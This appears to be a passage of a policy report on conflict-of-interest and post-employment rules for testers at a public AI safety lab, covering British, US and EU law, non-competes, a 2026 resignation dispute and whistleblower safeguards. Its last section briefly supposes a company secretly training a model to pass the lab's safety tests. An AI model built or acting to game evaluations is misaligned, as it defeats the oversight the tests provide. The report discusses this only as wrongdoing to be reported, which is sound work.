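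| Official secrets law | Damaging disclosure of certain government information | Criminal prosecution | Moderate for people who want to publish or speak freely |
| Waiting period before joining a tested company | Fresh knowledge reaching a competitor | Withholding approval, or stopping pay during the wait | High if unpaid |
| Ban on lobbying | Use of old contacts to influence the government | Current staff refuse and report such approaches | Low for engineers, higher for policy staff and managers |
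| Ban on particular files or subjects | Use of a competitor's secrets in closely related work | A written promise from the new employer | Moderate, because it makes the person less useful |
| Recusal once job talks start | Favouritism in the final months | A duty to declare talks, backed by discipline | Low, if declaring them carries no penalty |
| Early removal of access | Exposure to new secrets, and copying of files | Computer permissions and logs | Low, though staff may feel distrusted |

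Confidentiality rules work best when a breach leaves a trace, such as a copied file, and badly when a person can use what they know without mentioning it. For example, a former tester may save new colleagues months by steering them away from a method that failed at the lab, and the lab would probably never find out.

Official secrets law is a stronger deterrent but covers fewer kinds of information. Under Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989, former civil servants can go to prison for up to two years for damaging disclosures about matters such as defence, intelligence or international relations. An unreleased model's training method would usually fall outside those categories, so the lab and the company would have to rely on the civil law of confidence.

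Lobbying bans mainly suit politicians and senior officials. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* describes two-year bans on former prime minister Rishi Sunak and his chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith. Both could still work for Anthropic, Sunak as an adviser and Booth-Smith as head of external affairs. Such a ban would barely affect an engineer whose new job involves no contact with government.

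Recusal is easy to arrange and every lab should require it, but the patent study suggests it comes too late to remove all favouritism. Examiners were lenient towards firms that never hired them, presumably before any job talks had begun. Removing access is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the departing employee's honesty. Labs have to do it as soon as someone declares job talks, and staff will declare them promptly only if they can do so without losing pay or a good reference.

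### The rules in Britain, the United States and the EU

Britain's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated in October 2025, apply to all civil servants, including junior technical staff and those on fixed-term contracts. The rules last two years after departure for senior civil servants and normally one year for everyone else, though a department can extend the one-year period to two years for particular posts.

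Below the top grades, leavers need approval only if they meet at least one of seven conditions. Three of these would apply to most testers who want to join a company they have tested: recent official dealings with it, privileged information that affects it, and access to its competitors' commercially sensitive information. The list of people covered mentions civil servants seconded elsewhere but not people seconded into government, so a lab should put equivalent terms in its secondment agreements.

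The department can approve the job, impose a waiting period or restrict the work. According to the guidance on the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, it can also advise that a job is unsuitable, because conditions and waiting periods can't always deal with the risk from commercially sensitive information. Departments treat a return to a former career as less risky. That would help a tester who came from a frontier company, although that tester may also know best how to use a rival's secrets. Academic jobs need only a shorter application, which gives people a small incentive to stay in public research.

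The 2025 reform mainly changed who advises on senior people. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments closed, and the Civil Service Commission took over its work on top officials and special advisers. Departments still handle the vast majority of applications, according to Stuart's *Advising on exits*. A tester at the UK AI Security Institute would therefore normally get a decision from the institute's parent department, which may want to keep good relations with the company concerned.

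Enforcement is weak, and further changes are likely. In June 2026 the Civil Service Commission asked for suggestions on changing the rules (Civil Service World, *Civil Service Commission launches consultation on changes to revolving-doors rules*, 2026). A month later the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a standards watchdog, urged the government to consider penalties for people who break them (Civil Service World, *Cabinet Office "should explore sanctions" for breaches of Business Appointment Rules*, 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, sees reform as part of opening up the civil service to outsiders (*Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*).

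The main American law, 18 U.S.C. 207, is a criminal statute that restricts former federal employees' contact with the government rather than their employment. Former employees of any rank may never try to influence the government for someone else on a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their official responsibility in their last year. Senior staff, broadly those with basic pay of nearly $200,000 or more, also may not lobby their former agency on any matter for a year after leaving.

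A junior tester at the US institute could therefore join a company the day after testing its model and start improving that model. The tester probably could not argue the company's case to the government about that evaluation, though the law lets former staff supply scientific information under procedures the agency accepts. A companion law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars officials from working on a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

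Former officials can quickly return to their old agency on new business. Over one five-year period, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving, according to Chicago Booth.

The EU's power over junior staff is the broadest of the three. Article 16 of its Staff Regulations requires people who leave to declare any job they intend to take within two years. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. If the institution doesn't respond within 30 working days, the job counts as approved. The article also applies to temporary and contract agents, so it covers technical specialists at the European AI Office. Former senior officials are banned for one year from lobbying their old institution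 about matters they were responsible for.

An intergovernmental lab would have to write its own version of these limits. Since it has little power over people who have left, it could pay them monthly during a waiting period and stop the payments if they broke the terms.

### Non-compete clauses at AI companies

Companies try to solve the same problem with non-compete clauses, which bar former employees from joining a competitor for a set time. Whether these are enforceable depends mostly on where the employee works.

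California treats nearly all non-compete clauses as void, even if the employee signed them elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, therefore can't use them to stop their Californian staff from leaving for competitors. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes across the United States in 2024, but a court struck down the rule and the agency stopped defending it in 2025. State law still largely governs these clauses.

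British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider or longer than reasonably necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain, and paying them during that time. The British government began consulting later that year on whether to limit or ban non-competes. In Germany non-competes can last up to two years, but the employer must pay the person at least half their former earnings during that period.

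Californian companies rely instead on confidentiality agreements and lawsuits. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. A company needs evidence that someone took something to win such a case, but not to enforce a non-compete.

A long ban is harder to justify at a public lab when a researcher in San Francisco can leave one frontier company on Friday and join its rival on Monday, knowing far more about the first company's models than an outside tester would. However, a tester may have seen unreleased models from several companies, none of which chose to employ that person. A British lab might also struggle to enforce a waiting period against someone who moved to California. The lab would do better to get companies to accept the waiting period in the agreements that give it access to their models.

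### Matt Clifford's move from ARIA to Anthropic

The most prominent British dispute of 2026 concerned Matt Clifford, who joined a frontier AI company while still in a public post. He had built the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, advised the prime minister on AI and written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. He had also chaired ARIA, the research funding agency, since its founding four years earlier.

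According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to work for Anthropic. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August the department's interim permanent secretary agreed to conditions that would let Clifford stay at ARIA. He would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop information from ARIA being used to Anthropic's advantage.

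Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs on 2 September, a role in which he would deal with governments outside North America. ARIA also had a commercial licence for Anthropic's technology, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how officials had assessed it, how they would protect commercially valuable information, and whether they would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to solve.

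Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he didn't want the Anthropic job to distract from the agency's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out. He agreed to stay until 6 November, at the government's request, while it looked for a successor.

The conditions for those two months were stricter. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might give the company a disproportionate benefit, and could not use his position to support its fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was applying the conditions.

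ARIA replied to critics that the department had formally reviewed the original arrangement. Anthropic said that Clifford had taken no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and had no access to them. ARIA's executives had handled those discussions separately, with outside lawyers. McDonald expressed confidence in the new conditions but asked officials to look for ways the department could better manage conflicts of interest.

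Onwurah welcomed the resignation and kept asking for the original assessments. Tom Brake, of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to be cautious. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy* that British start-ups would have to compete with a lobbyist who was meant to be their champion, though nobody accused Clifford of acting improperly.

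Officials had treated the conflict as a matter of particular decisions and documents, which recusal can address, but MPs objected to one person having duties to both organisations at once. Because recusal doesn't remove those dual duties, a safety lab should forbid its staff, board members and part-time advisers from also holding posts at companies it tests. It should also publish the conditions for a senior move on the day the move becomes public. The case is less informative about testers, who have fewer political contacts but know much more about unreleased models.

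### What companies fear when they share models

Companies worry that what outsiders learn could help their competitors. Anthropic gave METR, the nonprofit evaluator, internal data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The published report had gaps, and a parliamentary committee asked for the full version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf because the missing details "could accelerate other AI developers". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

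A public lab's testers may see equally valuable details. A company that won't trust a committee of MPs with such details may also hesitate to share them with someone who could work for a rival next year.

The UK institute lost access to new models in September 2026, but staff moves were not the stated reason. According to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026), Anthropic declined to submit its latest model early that month, which raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

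A senior American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The US government reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 3 December, a British minister told Parliament in the written answer *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026) that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment.

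Tighter rules for departing staff would not have prevented this dispute. They could still help in negotiations with a company worried about its secrets, particularly if the lab can show who has seen each model and when their access ended.

### An evaluator with an offer from a tested company

Suppose a British evaluator on a three-year contract has tested unreleased models from two rivals, Company A and Company B. In month 30, Company A invites the evaluator to an interview.

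1. **The evaluator declares the interview.** The lab removes their access to both companies' models and files the same day. They might favour Company A, be too harsh on its competitor, or learn something new about Company B that Company A could use.
2. **A colleague rechecks recent work.** The colleague scores the evaluator's latest results for both companies again from the raw outputs, without seeing the original scores.
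3. **The evaluator moves to other work.** For the last six months, they test open-weight models, complete their records and train a successor.
4. **The department considers the job.** The evaluator has dealt with Company A and knows Company B's secrets, so they need approval before accepting an offer.
5. **The evaluator leaves in month 36.** They can start at Company A immediately, because they last saw Company B's unreleased work six months ago. For the first year they may not represent Company A in its dealings with the lab or work on anything closely based on what they saw at Company B. Company A confirms this in writing, and the duty of confidentiality never ends.

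The six-month wait is a judgment call. Leading open models are only about four to seven months behind closed ones, so much of what a tester knows about a model's abilities loses its commercial value within that time. Knowledge of a training method or an unfixed weakness could stay valuable for longer, and the lab could set a longer wait for staff who have it.

The cost depends on when the talks begin. The evaluator's six months of paid leave cost nothing extra because they fall within the contract. If the company had approached the evaluator in month 35, five of those months would fall after the contract ended, costing £62,500 at the earlier examples' rate of £150,000 a year. A fixed one-year wait from the last day of employment would cost £150,000, however long ago the evaluator had last seen a secret. The waiting period should therefore start when the evaluator last had access to secrets,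 not on the last day of employment.

### When the lab itself forces people out

A waiting period is easier to defend if the person chose to leave, because someone who resigns for a higher salary can delay the move or turn it down. An employee who reaches a service limit has to find another job, and in AI safety many of the available jobs are at the companies the lab tests. The lab would be ending their employment and then barring them from the work they are best qualified for.

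An unpaid wait would be especially hard on people with short contracts. Six months without pay would cost someone on £100,000 a year £50,000, a sixth of everything they earned in a three-year contract. After nine years' work, the same loss would be about an eighteenth of their earnings. Applicants who expect to leave for a company would treat the wait as a pay cut.

A lab could afford to give paid leave to everyone who leaves to join a company, but the cost would be significant. In the 200-person example, about 20 people a year leave for companies, and six months' paid leave for each would cost about £1.5 million, or 5% of the payroll. Around £630,000 of that would go to people who had reached a limit, and the rest to people who had resigned. The total would be lower if many of the 20 had never worked on unreleased models.

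Because the lab knows when each contract ends, it has a cheaper option: it can move all staff off unreleased models six months before they reach their limit, whether or not they have an offer, and use the time for the handovers and records it needs anyway. This still takes up a sixth of a three-year contract. If learning the job takes another six months, the lab gets only two years of full testing from each person, compared with eight under a nine-year limit. This is another argument against short contracts for testers.

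People who resign rarely give six months' notice, so the lab would still need to put some of them on paid leave. It could reasonably pay them less than their full salary, as German law allows companies to do, but people whose contracts it chose not to extend should get full pay for the whole waiting period.

### Protecting whistleblowers

None of these restrictions should stop former staff from reporting danger or wrongdoing through lawful channels. British law voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a crime or a health and safety risk to an appropriate person, and MPs are among the official recipients. But the law doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defence. The lab should therefore appoint an independent person with the necessary security clearance to hear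 concerns about classified work from current and former staff.

Exit agreements can silence people even when they don't mention whistleblowing. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it. A public lab that pays former staff during a waiting period would have similar power over them, so it should state in the contract that lawful disclosures can never affect the payments.

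Legislators may also want to hear from former staff. In September 2026 the UK Parliament invited Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, to give evidence (Koopman, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK parliament*). Parliamentary privilege prevents anyone from suing a witness over evidence given to a committee. At exit interviews, the lab could tell leavers about this protection and give them the names of the people they can approach.

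The ban on contacting former colleagues needs an exception too. If the evaluator in the example discovers that Company A has secretly trained a model to pass the lab's tests, the lab should hear about it first. British rules define lobbying as an attempt to benefit oneself or one's organisation, so such a warning probably wouldn't count as lobbying. The lab should put the exception in writing anyway, because a new employee who is unsure of the rules may say nothing.
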